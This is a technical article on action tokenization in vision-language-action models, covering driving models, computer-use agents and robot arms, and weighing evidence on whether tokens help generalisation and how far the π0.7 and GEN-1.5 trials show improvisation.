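NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they produce a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls it a Chain of Causation. For the lane change, the explanation might read, "Change lanes to the left because the vehicle ahead is slow and the left lane is clear."

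The training data tie each explanation to a decision. Annotators choose at most one decision about speed and one about lateral position from a fixed list, then cite only causes visible in the preceding two seconds of video. For a lane change, they label the moment half a second before the car starts to leave the centre of its lane. These rules exclude vague advice ("be cautious") and explanations based on events the car could not yet have observed. Software using large vision-language models labels most of the data, and people check or write roughly a tenth.

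The trajectory has 64 points at intervals of a tenth of a second, but the model predicts an acceleration a and a curvature κ for each one instead of a position. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn. The developers first tried positions and found that sensor noise made training less stable. Software recovers the path from the controls by updating the car's speed v and heading θ at every step:

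vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + 0.1aᵢ

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + 0.1κᵢvᵢ + 0.005κᵢaᵢ

It then advances the position using the average of the old and new velocities. This rules out some impossible paths, such as a car sliding sideways.

In the lane-change example, the acceleration is zero throughout. The curvature starts at about 0.0027 per metre, a gentle left turn with a radius of 370 m. The first step turns the car by 0.3 degrees and moves it 2 m forwards and half a centimetre to the left. After two seconds, the curvature has fallen to zero and the car points 4 degrees to the left of the lane. An equal curve to the right then straightens it.

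A conventional controller follows this path by comparing the car's measured position and heading with the plan and correcting the steering. For a car with 2.9 m between its axles, following the plan never requires turning the front wheels more than half a degree. However, the wheels would have to reach that angle instantly at the start, which no steering system can do, so the controller smooths the change.

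As in the knowledge-insulation recipe for π0.5, the action tokens are used mainly for training. Binning the 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures gives 128 tokens, which the main network learns to predict after the explanation. Because the explanation and the movement are in one token sequence, the developers can also use reinforcement learning to make them agree. On the road, an action expert produces the trajectory by flow matching, by default in ten steps, which is much faster than generating 128 tokens. Each layer of the expert uses the activations stored in the matching layer of the main network (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). Those activations come from both the explanation and the images, so the written reason can influence the path, though it may not improve driving.

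The original model in the family, now called Alpamayo 1, has 10 billion parameters, and version 1.5 added navigation instructions in text. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters. It can also output "meta-actions", short labels such as "yield" or "change lanes" that NVIDIA suggests a conventional planner could use. In December, NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo 2 Edge to humanoids, four-legged robots and other machines. That version has two billion parameters and outputs waypoints, each with a position and a heading, for the machine's own motion controller.

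### Which models drive cars

MotionLM and EMMA are research models. Hwang and colleagues list obstacles to using EMMA in the real world, including its computing needs and its inability to combine camera images with lidar or radar. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a single-network design like EMMA is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale (*Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

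Alpamayo-R1 has driven a test car on city streets with a latency of 99 milliseconds, but NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview last updated in August, describes the Alpamayo models as "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes." Carmakers are meant to train smaller models to imitate them and put the smaller models in vehicles.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large foundation model in which a fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects, while a vision-language model trained with Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to produce the car's trajectory and predict what other road users will do. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller versions for its fleet. Separate software checks every trajectory before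 the car follows it.

*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. It also describes vision-language models as too slow for real-time control on their own. Neither Waymo account specifies how the onboard models encode a trajectory, so it is unclear whether they represent it as tokens.

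Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that such systems alone did not meet its safety bar. Understanding AI suspects the approaches differ less than either side admits, partly because Wayve's diagram includes a separate safety subsystem.

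### The screenshot-action loop

A computer agent works in turns. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task and a record of earlier steps. The model outputs one action, or sometimes a few, which the software carries out. The software then waits for the screen to update and takes another screenshot. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished, or after a set number of steps.

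UI-TARS, an open model that ByteDance released in January 2025, replies with a short thought and then a command, such as a click at given coordinates, text to type, a key combination, a drag or a scroll. It can also use commands to wait, declare the task finished or ask the user for help. The thoughts and commands are ordinary text, so the underlying vision-language model needs no new output layer. UI-TARS's successor, UI-TARS-2, can also work with files and a command line.

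### Pointing at a button

Most of these commands are easy to write as text, but a click also needs a location. Some agents, such as Anthropic's computer-use tool, give it in pixels. Others use a grid with the same number of steps on every screen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, released in October 2025, divides the screen into 1,000 steps in each direction, and the first UI-TARS used a similar grid from 0 to 1,000.

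Suppose a screen is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, and the centre of a "Submit" button is 1,403 pixels from the left and 617 from the top. On the 0–1,000 grid:

x = 1,000 × 1,403 / 1,920 = 730.7, which rounds to 731

y = 1,000 × 617 / 1,080 = 571.3, which rounds to 571

The model outputs "731, 571". Converting these numbers back to pixels gives (1,403.5, 616.7), about half a pixel too far right and a third of a pixel too high. The rounding error on this screen is at most 0.96 pixels horizontally and 0.54 vertically. The maximum doubles on a screen with twice as many pixels in each direction, but it is still too small to matter for a button 120 pixels wide.

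Finding the button is the harder part. If software shrinks a screenshot from 3,840 to 1,280 pixels across to save computation, a 24-pixel icon becomes an 8-pixel blur, and precise coordinates can't restore the lost detail.

Wrong digits matter more than rounding. Suppose the model writes each digit as a separate token and the correct coordinate is 731. Writing 732 moves the click 2 pixels, so it still hits the button, but writing 831 moves it 192 pixels, probably onto something else. Standard next-token training penalises a wrong digit according to how little probability the model gave the right one, regardless of how far the click would land from the button.

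An older method used binned mouse movements. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to play Minecraft with a keyboard and mouse at 20 actions a second. They divided mouse movement along each axis into 11 bins, narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, which gives 121 combinations. This suits a game in which moving the mouse turns the player's view, because a turn has no fixed destination on the screen. Clicking an on-screen button is slower with this method than with a coordinate click, which takes one action. The pointer needs several steps to reach the button, but the model can correct its aim along the way.

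Agents can also avoid coordinates. Web browsers and many programs keep a structured list of what is on the screen, partly so that screen readers can describe it to blind users. Software can give the model that list, which might include the entry "e12: button, Submit", and the model replies with a call to click e12. This avoids rounding error, and the call still works if the button has moved since the screenshot. The method fails when a program draws its own graphics without labelling them, or when the agent has only a video feed of a remote desktop.

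Small mistakes can also matter more when a model outputs element names instead of coordinates. Outputting 732 instead of 731 moves a click only slightly, but outputting e13 instead of e12 might click "Delete" instead of "Submit". Learned codebooks for arm movements have the same weakness, since codes with adjacent numbers can stand for very different movements.

### Arms, cars and computers compared

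The three kinds of machine differ most in how long they can wait. A web form usually stays the same while a model takes three seconds to reply. In that time, the car in the lane-change example travels 61 m. A robot arm can often pause safely, unless it is pouring something or holding a slippery object.

Training data are also easier to get for some tasks than for others. Every ordinary drive records what the car's sensors measured and what the driver did. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video. Robot arm data build up slowly because someone usually has to operate the robot. Videos of people using computers are plentiful, but few include a log of the keys and mouse movements. Baker and colleagues recorded about 2,000 hours of Minecraft play with such logs and used them to train a model to infer the actions from video. They then used the model to label about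 70,000 hours of Minecraft footage from the internet.

| | Arms | Cars | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rate | Two or three new chunks a second for π0.7, each with 50 actions | Up to about ten new plans a second at Alpamayo-R1's latency | Usually one action per model reply, often seconds apart |
| Reversibility | The arm can put most objects back, but can't undo a spill or breakage | The driver can correct a drift, but not a collision | Many actions have an undo; a sent message or payment may not |
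| Feedback | Cameras and joint sensors; contact forces are often hard to observe | Continuous sensor data, from traffic that reacts to the car | A new screenshot after each action, sometimes before the page has loaded |
| Training data | 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1 | About 115,000 hours of video for Alpamayo 2 Super | About 70,000 hours of automatically labelled video for Video PreTraining |
| A one-token error | With binning, a fraction of a millimetre if the token is off by one; with a learned codebook, possibly an unrelated movement | In the MotionLM example, almost 2 m after four seconds if nothing corrects it | From 2 to 192 pixels if one digit is off by one in the example; with element names, possibly the wrong button |

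## Do tokens themselves help? Controlled comparisons

Tokens let engineers reuse a language model to control a machine, and they might also help the machine cope with unfamiliar settings. A vision-language model has learned from the web what a courgette looks like and what "the smallest cup" means, and the weights that hold this knowledge also predict tokens. If movements are tokens too, the same weights produce them, so the knowledge should carry over to movement. A separate network that outputs continuous numbers would have to learn to use that knowledge from robot data alone.

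The same success in a new kitchen could have other explanations. A larger pretrained model may recognise the courgette whatever form its output takes. More varied robot data may include something similar, and a better prompt may supply part of the solution. To attribute the success to the tokens, researchers have to change the encoding while keeping the model, data and prompt the same.

### RT-2 with and without web data

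The idea goes back to RT-2, which Brohan and colleagues tested in about 6,000 trials in 2023. All the policies they compared learned from the same robot demonstrations. On familiar tasks, the two main versions of RT-2 succeeded in 91% and 93% of trials, and the far smaller RT-1 succeeded in 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, each version of RT-2 averaged 62%, compared with 32% for RT-1.

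The researchers then varied how they trained one of the models. With five billion parameters and no pretraining, it averaged 9% in the unfamiliar settings. Fine-tuning a pretrained copy on robot data raised this to 42%. Mixing the original web data into the fine-tuning, which they called co-fine-tuning, gave 44%. A model with 55 billion parameters scored 52% without the web data and 63% with it.

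Web data therefore seem to have helped the large model keep what it had learned, but the small model gained only two points, which means little. Size mattered more, since the large co-fine-tuned model scored 19 points higher than the small one. The 9% probably exaggerates the value of pretraining, because 130,000 demonstrations are few for training five billion parameters from scratch. RT-1 had no vision-language pretraining either, and it reached 32% with 35 million parameters.

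RT-2 also handled instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as "move apple to 3". The larger version succeeded in 60% of these tests, compared with 17% for RT-1. But its movements stayed close to those in the robot data. It did poorly at wiping with a towel or using tools, and a small version trained to push blocks around a table let a pen roll off the edge.

These results cannot show whether tokens helped, because RT-1 and every version of RT-2 output binned tokens. One version of RT-2 used its model's own number tokens, and the other used overwritten tokens whose earlier meanings had nothing to do with position. Both averaged 62%, which suggests that the choice of tokens mattered little. However, the underlying models also differed in size and pretraining, and one had already seen robot images similar to those in the tests.

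Lian and colleagues describe VLM2VLA, a system that expresses robot commands in ordinary words already in the model's vocabulary. "Move left" fits what the model already knows about directions, whereas the model learns that "158" stands for a movement only during robot training. Using words should therefore reduce forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge that fine-tuning can cause. Testing this would require comparing words with numbered tokens on the same model and data.

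### Tokens against continuous output

In January 2025, Pertsch and colleagues compared the two kinds of output more directly. Starting from the same pretrained model, they trained one version of π0 to predict FAST tokens and another to generate continuous movements by flow matching. With less than 50 hours of robot data, the two performed about equally well. On a larger table-clearing dataset, the flow-matching version needed three times as many training steps as the token version to reach high performance. On their full collection of robot data, it needed five times as much computing time to match the token version.

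In one test, they trained both versions on the DROID dataset and tried them on a new table with new objects. The flow-matching version often ignored the instruction and scored lower than the token version. This fits the hypothesis, but the versions differed in more than their encoding. The flow-matching version had an action expert with 300 million untrained weights, while the token version had no new network to train. The advantage also did not reappear in a later test, where Driess and colleagues scored π0 at 0.49 and the FAST version at 0.45 on the same set of tasks, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

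Driess and colleagues also tested designs that separate the effect of continuous output from that of untrained weights. One, Transfusion, generates continuous movements through the main network and adds only small new layers for reading and writing actions. It followed instructions better than π0 on the table-clearing task. This shows that a model with continuous output can follow language well, and that the untrained expert is a more likely cause of π0's weaker instruction following.

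Their own recipe, knowledge insulation, instead blocks the expert's gradients from reaching the main network. They asked a robot to put particular items in a drawer in a kitchen absent from the training data. Policies without this block followed the instructions less well. On table clearing, however, a policy with unblocked gradients also followed instructions well once its training included ordinary images and text from the web. The web data mattered most when a robot had to move objects absent from its own data.

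### Pretraining the action expert

If untrained weights cause the trouble, training the expert beforehand should help even when the robot's output is continuous. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *APT* (June 2026). They attribute poor language following to an imbalance in robot data. A demonstration may contain hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction, so a new expert can learn to guess the task from the image and ignore the words.

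They split the policy into two factors:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

Here a is the movement, v the images and ℓ the instruction. The first factor is how plausible the movement is in this scene regardless of the instruction, and the second is how well the instruction fits that movement. If a carrot and a cup are on the table, reaching for either might have a probability of 0.5 without an instruction. If "pick up the carrot" is nine times as likely to accompany a reach for the carrot as a reach for the cup, the probabilities become 0.9 for the carrot and 0.1 for the cup.

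Training follows the same order. The expert first learns from images and movements alone, while the vision-language model stays frozen. The researchers then add the instructions and train the whole policy, which learns the second factor implicitly. They tested four versions on a simulated pick-and-place benchmark, and the table gives the success rates in percent.

| Action expert | Gradients into the main network | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
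|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Allowed | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Untrained | Blocked | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Pretrained | Blocked | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Pretrained | Allowed | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

With gradients allowed, pretraining the expert added 10 points for familiar objects and 28 for new ones, and made blocking gradients unnecessary. All four versions produce continuous movements, so this is good evidence that a policy can generalise better without changing its output to tokens.

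On a real robot, the pretrained version succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with new objects, while π0.5 succeeded in 36. Some of these trials also had new containers and surroundings. With familiar objects, the two were nearly equal, at 29 and 27 out of 30. This comparison is less controlled than the one in the table because the two policies use different pretrained models and data.

Tokens are not enough on their own, either. Xu and colleagues also report results on LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark in which objects swap positions or the instruction names a different object in the same scene. OpenVLA, whose original design outputs binned tokens, and π0 both scored zero throughout, while the best version of APT averaged 27%.

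Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied policies that fail when someone rewords an instruction, and they trace the failure to the link between language and action. In one policy, VLA-Adapter, they replaced the internal signal from the reworded instruction with the one from the standard wording, just before the last block of the action module, and success rose from 60% to 96%. Other tests showed that the signal from the reworded instruction usually still identified the right task, so the action module received the information but did not use it correctly. The researchers then supplied the instruction's meaning through a separate, frozen text encoder and retrained the action module. This raised success on reworded instructions from 47% to 71% without changing how the policy encodes actions. However,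 rewording tests only language, because the required movement stays the same.

### Twenty-two tokenizers

Even if tokens are not the source of generalisation, some may work much better than others. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared 22 learned tokenizers, which combined three network designs with five ways of quantising and used either shared or separate parameters for the successive tokens. In the main tests, each tokenizer turned eight steps of movement into eight tokens, and the researchers trained the same kind of policy on each.

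To find out how accurately a tokenizer must reproduce movements, the researchers added random noise to the output of a flow-matching policy until it began to fail. How much noise the policy tolerated depended on the task. A noise level that cut success on the Square task from 79% to 3% left success on the Lift task at 64%. Once a tokenizer's errors were within the tolerated range, extra accuracy did not predict success. Within one large group of tokenizers, bigger errors even tended to accompany higher success.

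In a further test, the researchers passed the flow-matching policy's movements through a tokenizer and back before the robot executed them, so no network had to predict tokens. Success stayed fairly high across 63 tokenizers. When policies had to predict the tokens, success was usually lower and varied much more, so most of that variation came from predicting the tokens.

### Match, benign mismatch, uncontrolled mismatch

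Policies rarely predict the exact tokens that encode the demonstrator's movement. On demonstrations held back from training, the predicted sequence matched in at most 3.8% of cases, apart from two faulty tokenizer-task pairs. Chen and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator moves the gripper 20 mm forwards, and the tokenizer encodes this as "7, 3", which decodes to 19 mm.

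- **Match:** The policy predicts "7, 3" and the gripper moves 19 mm. The 1 mm error is the reconstruction error, which tokenizer training keeps small.
- **Benign mismatch:** The policy predicts "7, 4", the code for a 22 mm movement in another demonstration that would also have worked here. The code decodes to 21 mm, so the error is again 1 mm. It could not exceed 3 mm, which is the 2 mm between the two demonstrated movements plus the 1 mm reconstruction error.
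- **Uncontrolled mismatch:** The policy predicts "8, 3", which encodes no movement in the demonstrations. It might decode to a harmless 21 mm forwards or to 60 mm sideways. A code for a demonstrated movement that doesn't suit this situation, such as backing away, also belongs here.

"Uncontrolled" means that training sets no useful limit on the error, though the movement may still work. For example, an engineer could add a metre to every movement decoded from an unused sequence without changing the policy's or the tokenizer's training score.

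The average error is

E = E₀ + (1 − p)M

where p is the probability of a match, E₀ is what the matches contribute, and M is the average error of the mismatches. With p at 0.038 or less, M applies to more than 96% of predictions.

ProAct, the researchers' new training method for tokenizers, addresses both factors in the last term. Corrupting tokens during training, as described earlier, reduces M. ProAct also makes the right tokens easier to predict by encouraging wider margins between typical movements and the borders between codes. For example, if the border between codes 7 and 8 lies at 20 mm, two people who respond to the same image by moving 19.9 and 20.1 mm give the policy contradictory targets. Encouraging wider margins made reconstruction about 7% less accurate, but the policy still succeeded more often.

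Across the three simulated benchmarks, ProAct raised success by an average of 11.3 percentage points when the robot executed all eight steps before predicting again. This average excludes two tokenizers that scored zero with ordinary training. On a real arm that stacked blocks and hung up cups, total successes across five tokenizers rose from 56 in 300 trials to 166 in 300, a gain of 36.7 percentage points.

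Not every tokenizer improved, and one fell from 48% to 23% on a two-armed benchmark when the robot executed four steps at a time. The researchers trained each tokenizer only once, but when they retrained two of the policies ten times each, the best and worst runs on Square differed by 14 points for one policy and 17 for the other. The average over many tokenizers is therefore more reliable than any single comparison.

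### Why a new token sequence is not a new method

Many sequences that were absent from the demonstrations worked. Chen and colleagues tested this by restricting policies to sequences that appeared in the training data. Success rates fell in 53 of 66 combinations of tokenizer and task. The average loss was 15 to 20 points, depending on the task.

New sequences are weak evidence of invention because they are almost unavoidable. Eight tokens from a vocabulary of 128 allow about 72 quadrillion sequences, while the training data for one experiment contained about 180,000 distinct chunks. Even with plain binning, only 10 of the 116,977 eight-token openings that policies predicted during trials had appeared in training.

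If a carrot lies 2 mm from its closest position in the demonstrations, the correct token sequence may be new even though the reach is familiar. A policy that could only replay old sequences would miss slightly, which may be why the restriction did so much harm. Adjusting a known movement to a new position is useful, but it is not improvisation in the sense used here.

A robot can also improvise using only familiar sequences. To tip a tall jar and get the carrot out, it might use one sequence for gripping, another for lifting and another for turning the wrist. An eight-step chunk lasts 0.4 seconds at 20 steps a second, but a method usually takes much longer and depends on the order of many chunks. To find out whether the robot improvised, an observer has to compare whole attempts with the demonstrations.

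### Accuracy and generalisation

Chen and colleagues tested their policies on tasks from the demonstrations, though with different starting positions. The gains from ProAct are therefore in accuracy on familiar tasks, and are little evidence of what a policy would do if its usual method were blocked.

Lian and colleagues also compared tokenizers on altered tasks, using the same pretrained model and training set-up for each. On LIBERO, their tokenizer, ActionPiece, reached 94.8%, 1.1 points above the best alternative. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the benchmark in seven ways that were absent from training, it reached 68.8%, a lead of 4.5 points. Because scores were lower on LIBERO-Plus, there was more room for improvement. ActionPiece had about 17% fewer failures than the best alternative on the familiar tasks and 13% fewer on the altered ones. The better encoding seems to have made the policy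 more accurate in general, with no extra benefit in unfamiliar conditions.

The evidence that tokens themselves cause generalisation is therefore weak. A better-supported view is that the useful knowledge comes from pretraining, and that predicting tokens is one good way to adapt a model to a robot without damaging that knowledge. Mixing in web data and pretraining the action expert also help. The effect of varied robot data has to be tested separately, as in the comparison Ai and colleagues made with π0.7.

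Even the clearest gains in these experiments were more in choosing what to reach for than in working out how to move. The robots faced new objects, wording or rooms, but the task was usually still to pick something up and put it somewhere. A decisive test of the hypothesis would compare two policies with the same pretrained model, data, prompt and number of untrained weights, one outputting tokens and the other continuous movements. Both would attempt tasks in which the demonstrated movement fails, such as getting a carrot out of a jar too deep for the gripper.

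## Developers' trials on tasks the robot was not trained for

The controlled comparisons mostly gave robots new objects to pick up. In 2026, several developers also published trials of whole tasks for which their robots had little or no training. In a few of these trials, the robot used a method that its demonstrators had not used.

Unlike outside testers, developers can search the training data for examples of a task, or retrain a policy with some of the data removed. But they also choose the tasks, word the instructions and decide which videos to release. Their trials can therefore show that a robot is able to do something, or that a new version does better than the last one under the same conditions, but not how often the robot would succeed at tasks that somebody else chose.

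### Short tasks without demonstrations

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has had the most detailed trials. Ai and colleagues tested whether it could press down the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe headphones and a ruler with a cloth, and spin a desk fan and a set of gears. The company had collected no robot data for any of these tasks. π0.7 could do them from a short instruction, and did about equally well when working from generated subgoal images.

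However, the training data probably include tasks similar to some of these. The same paper tests π0.7 on scooping coffee beans into a grinder and wiping a window dry, and the company had fine-tuned earlier models for tasks like these.

π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, and on known tasks with a robot that had never done them, it mostly succeeded 60–80% of the time. The gap suggests that the new tasks really were less familiar. At those rates, the robot fails at least one time in five, which is too often for most jobs. Physical Intelligence opened its models to other businesses in October. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune a model on it. The company did not offer the models as ready for any task.

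In two further tests, the developers gave instructions that went against the training data. In that data, robots that cleared a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the developers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when they had only collected data for moving it the other way. Earlier models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did much better, although it needed subgoal images for the microwave task. The policy was evidently doing more than repeating its usual behaviour in a familiar scene, but it was not improvising, because the instruction specified the task and the movements were ordinary.

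### Removing the most varied data

To test how much the variety of the training data mattered, Ai and colleagues trained two more versions of π0.7, each without a fifth of the robot data. They left out the fifth that covered the greatest variety of tasks for one version and a random fifth for the other. They then tried both versions on some of the new short tasks. On every one, the version trained without the most varied data did much worse than both the other version and the full model.

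This is the best causal evidence in the paper, because the two reduced versions differed only in which data they lacked. It shows that variety in the data helps beyond quantity alone, but not how it helps. Suppose the missing fifth held the only recordings of robots pressing down on soap pumps. The policy would then be worse at pressing the plunger because it had not trained on a similar task, and a general ability to combine skills might have nothing to do with it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing only the recordings most similar to each test task. That would be hard to do well, since the developers say that very large datasets are difficult to divide cleanly.

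π0.7 learned partly from recordings of earlier models at work. The developers left out any recordings from their tests of generalisation, which removed one obvious way for test data to leak into the training data.

Varied data also include many clumsy demonstrations. In a separate experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, a familiar task, the developers trained eight models from scratch, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the demonstrations, with and without the prompt's labels for speed and quality. With the labels, the policy kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average demonstration got worse, whereas without them, adding poorer demonstrations could make the policy worse.

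### Coaching through longer tasks

A single instruction was not enough for longer tasks. To toast a bagel, for example, the robot has to know and complete seven scored steps: open the toaster oven, insert the bagel, close the oven, turn the knob, fetch a plate from a cupboard, take out the toast and put it on the plate. If each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, the robot would finish fewer than half of its attempts.

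The developers therefore had a person watch the robot and coach it one step at a time, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". They tried this on toasting a bagel, loading an air fryer and unloading one. Coached this way, π0.7 did far better than the company's earlier models, which made little progress because they could not follow the unfamiliar instructions well enough. Generated subgoal images improved π0.7's results further.

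A second model with the same basic architecture then learned from the coaching sessions to produce the next instruction, given the camera images, the overall task and the steps so far. On five new tasks, π0.7 did roughly as well with this model's instructions as with a live coach. Coaching could be an easy way to teach a robot, since nobody had to steer the arm through the task at any stage.

The coach supplied the methods, so none of this was improvisation. π0.7 generated the movements for each step, on an appliance it had rarely or never handled.

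### The air fryer dispute

Loading the air fryer became the best-known and most disputed of these trials. In their announcement, Ai and colleagues say that without coaching the robot made a reasonable attempt and did part of the task after a few false starts, but finished it only with coaching. The related training data consisted of two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some material from DROID, all of which the developers called "quite different" from what their robot did.

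The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* examined the DROID clip, which the company had published alongside its own videos. In the clip, an arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. The article calls this structurally very close to loading a sweet potato, and compares the case to data contamination in language models, where a test question resembles something in the training text.

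The criticism is partly fair. The developers scored the task on four steps: opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, placing it in the basket and closing the air fryer. Together, the recordings cover opening, placing and closing. The remaining step, picking up a small object, is among the most common skills in robot data, so the task was less new than the announcement made it seem. However, the bottle clip shows a different arm handling a different object, so π0.7 could not have succeeded by replaying it. Its success involved a new object, robot body and combination of skills, but no new method.

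In the paper, Ai and colleagues accept that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills from other situations. They argue that such remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of old parts matters little in practice, as long as a user can simply ask for it.

Whether π0.7 can recombine skills widely or needs a recording of something very similar matters more to anyone trying to predict what the robot will do next than to someone who only wants the potato cooked. If it can recombine skills widely, it should handle a waffle iron about as well as an air fryer. If it needs a similar recording, its success will depend on what is in a dataset that its users can't inspect. A trial with one appliance can't settle which is the case. A fairer trial would use a dozen appliances, picked before anyone searched the data, and compare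 the success rate on each with how similar the closest recordings are.

### The jump from 5% to 95%

News reports about π0.7 often cited a rise in its success rate with the air fryer from 5% to 95%. These figures appear in neither the paper nor the company's announcement, and the reports give different causes for the rise. *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, attributes it to human guidance and gives 5% as the rate when the robot had no instructions. Inc. Russia attributes it to the wording of the command.

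Exame gives the figures right after quoting Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, from an interview with the technology site TechCrunch. Shi said that the fault sometimes lies with the people writing the prompts, not with the robot or the model. (The Portuguese version quotes her on "agile engineering", evidently a mistranslation of "prompt engineering".) The figures therefore most likely began as a remark to a journalist, without a published number of trials or a description of the two conditions. Exame is also not a reliable source for the details, since it seems to describe the training clips, including the one with the bottle, as things the new model did.

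If the robot succeeded because of step-by-step coaching, a person supplied the plan. If it succeeded because the request was better worded, the policy could already do the whole task and the developers had not yet found the right wording. The company's account documents only the effect of coaching. In either case, 95% would be an optimistic estimate of a new user's success rate, because the developers would have changed what they said after watching the robot fail at that task.

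### Known tasks on unfamiliar arms

The trials with new robot bodies give better evidence because gaps in the training data are easier to identify. Ai and colleagues knew which robots they had used to record each task, and they tested π0.7 on other robots. The hardest transfers were to the UR5e, an industrial arm much longer and heavier than the arms in most of the company's recordings.

| Task | Robot in the demonstrations | Robot in the trial | Result |
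|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several kinds | Small robot with two arms | π0.7 and both earlier models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two UR5e arms | Small robot with two arms | π0.7 and π0.6 did well; π0.5 did poorly |
| Putting two shirts in a grocery bag | Small robot with two arms | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than both earlier models |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small robot with two arms | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded in 80% of T-shirt trials |

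To judge how good 80% was, the developers recruited ten of their most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots remotely. The operators knew the small robot well, but they had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms and got no practice beforehand. Both they and the policy started with a shirt flat on the table. A trial counted as a success only if all three folds landed close to the intended lines and the result got full marks for neatness.

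The operators succeeded in 80.6% of trials and averaged 90.9% task progress. π0.7 averaged 85.6% task progress with generated subgoal images, which improved its folding considerably.

The success rates are nearly tied, but the comparison is imprecise. Each operator made three attempts, and with 30 trials the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The figure of 80.6% does not match 30 trials, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%, so the number of trials or the scoring must have differed slightly from the description. The paper does not report the number of trials for the policy.

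The UR5e's weight and imprecise grippers also make it hard for the operators to steer, and they could presumably fold a shirt by hand without trouble. Still, the comparison suits the company's practical aim of recording demonstrations on light, cheap robots and transferring the skills to heavy industrial arms that are difficult to steer by hand.

On two of the tasks, the robot's method differed from the demonstrators'. One was the one-armed bagging mentioned earlier, in which the UR5e's longer reach let it put the shirt in the bag without holding the bag open. The other was shirt folding. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper and pinned the cloth against the table before lifting it. The UR5e arms, which stand at the sides of the table, gripped the cloth from straight above.

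Both methods meet most of the conditions for improvisation. Nobody had recorded either task on the robot that performed it, and the methods served the goal and suited the arms. The folding success rate implies that the robot could grasp the cloth repeatedly, although the developers don't report how many trials used each method.

This involved little invention, however. Picking something up and dropping it into a container is among the most ordinary tasks for a one-armed robot. The company had recorded other tasks with two UR5e arms, such as packing the backpack, and those recordings probably contain many grasps from above. The policy may have combined what it had learned about folding with the way this robot usually moves. The generated images may also have contributed, since they showed plausible grasps for the UR5e and came from a separate model that had learned from web images and video.

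Having only one arm also limited which methods the robot could use. It could not hold the bag open while inserting the shirt, so the policy did not have to detect that the demonstrated method would fail. A harder test would leave that method possible but make it a poor choice, for example by giving a two-armed robot a stiff bag that stays open by itself and rewarding it for finishing quickly.

### GEN-1.5: learning from one example

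In August 2026, the robotics company Generalist AI showed its robot each new task once. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model whose input holds 30 seconds of video and other sensor data. To teach the model a task, a person inserts a 3- to 12-second recording of sensor readings and movements into that input. The network's weights don't change. The model has to infer the goal from the recording and then pursue it with the objects in new positions.

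On ten short tasks it was not trained for, such as opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. The developers then fine-tuned the model on about 50 demonstrations per task, lasting five minutes in total. After ten training steps, each a single update of the weights, average success rose to 83%. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps to learn a new task. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has.

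The model can also combine examples. Given one recording of a pencil pouch being unzipped and another of money being removed from it, the robot did both in sequence and added movements that neither recording contained, such as changing its grip between the two tasks. A recording from a simulator also worked, even though the pretraining data included no simulation.

These results are evidence of fast learning and some compositional generalisation. The averages of 59% and 83% provide little evidence of improvisation, because in every trial the model had been shown someone doing the task. Scenes that no longer matched the demonstrations provide more relevant evidence.

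In one trial, the developers fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. They then gave the robot other objects. It used a banana to sweep the block into the bowl. With a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. In another trial, the fine-tuning data showed a block going into an open bowl, and the developers covered the bowl with a sheet of paper. The robot took the paper off first. When a Lego brick stuck to the fingertips of one gripper, the robot pulled it off with the other.

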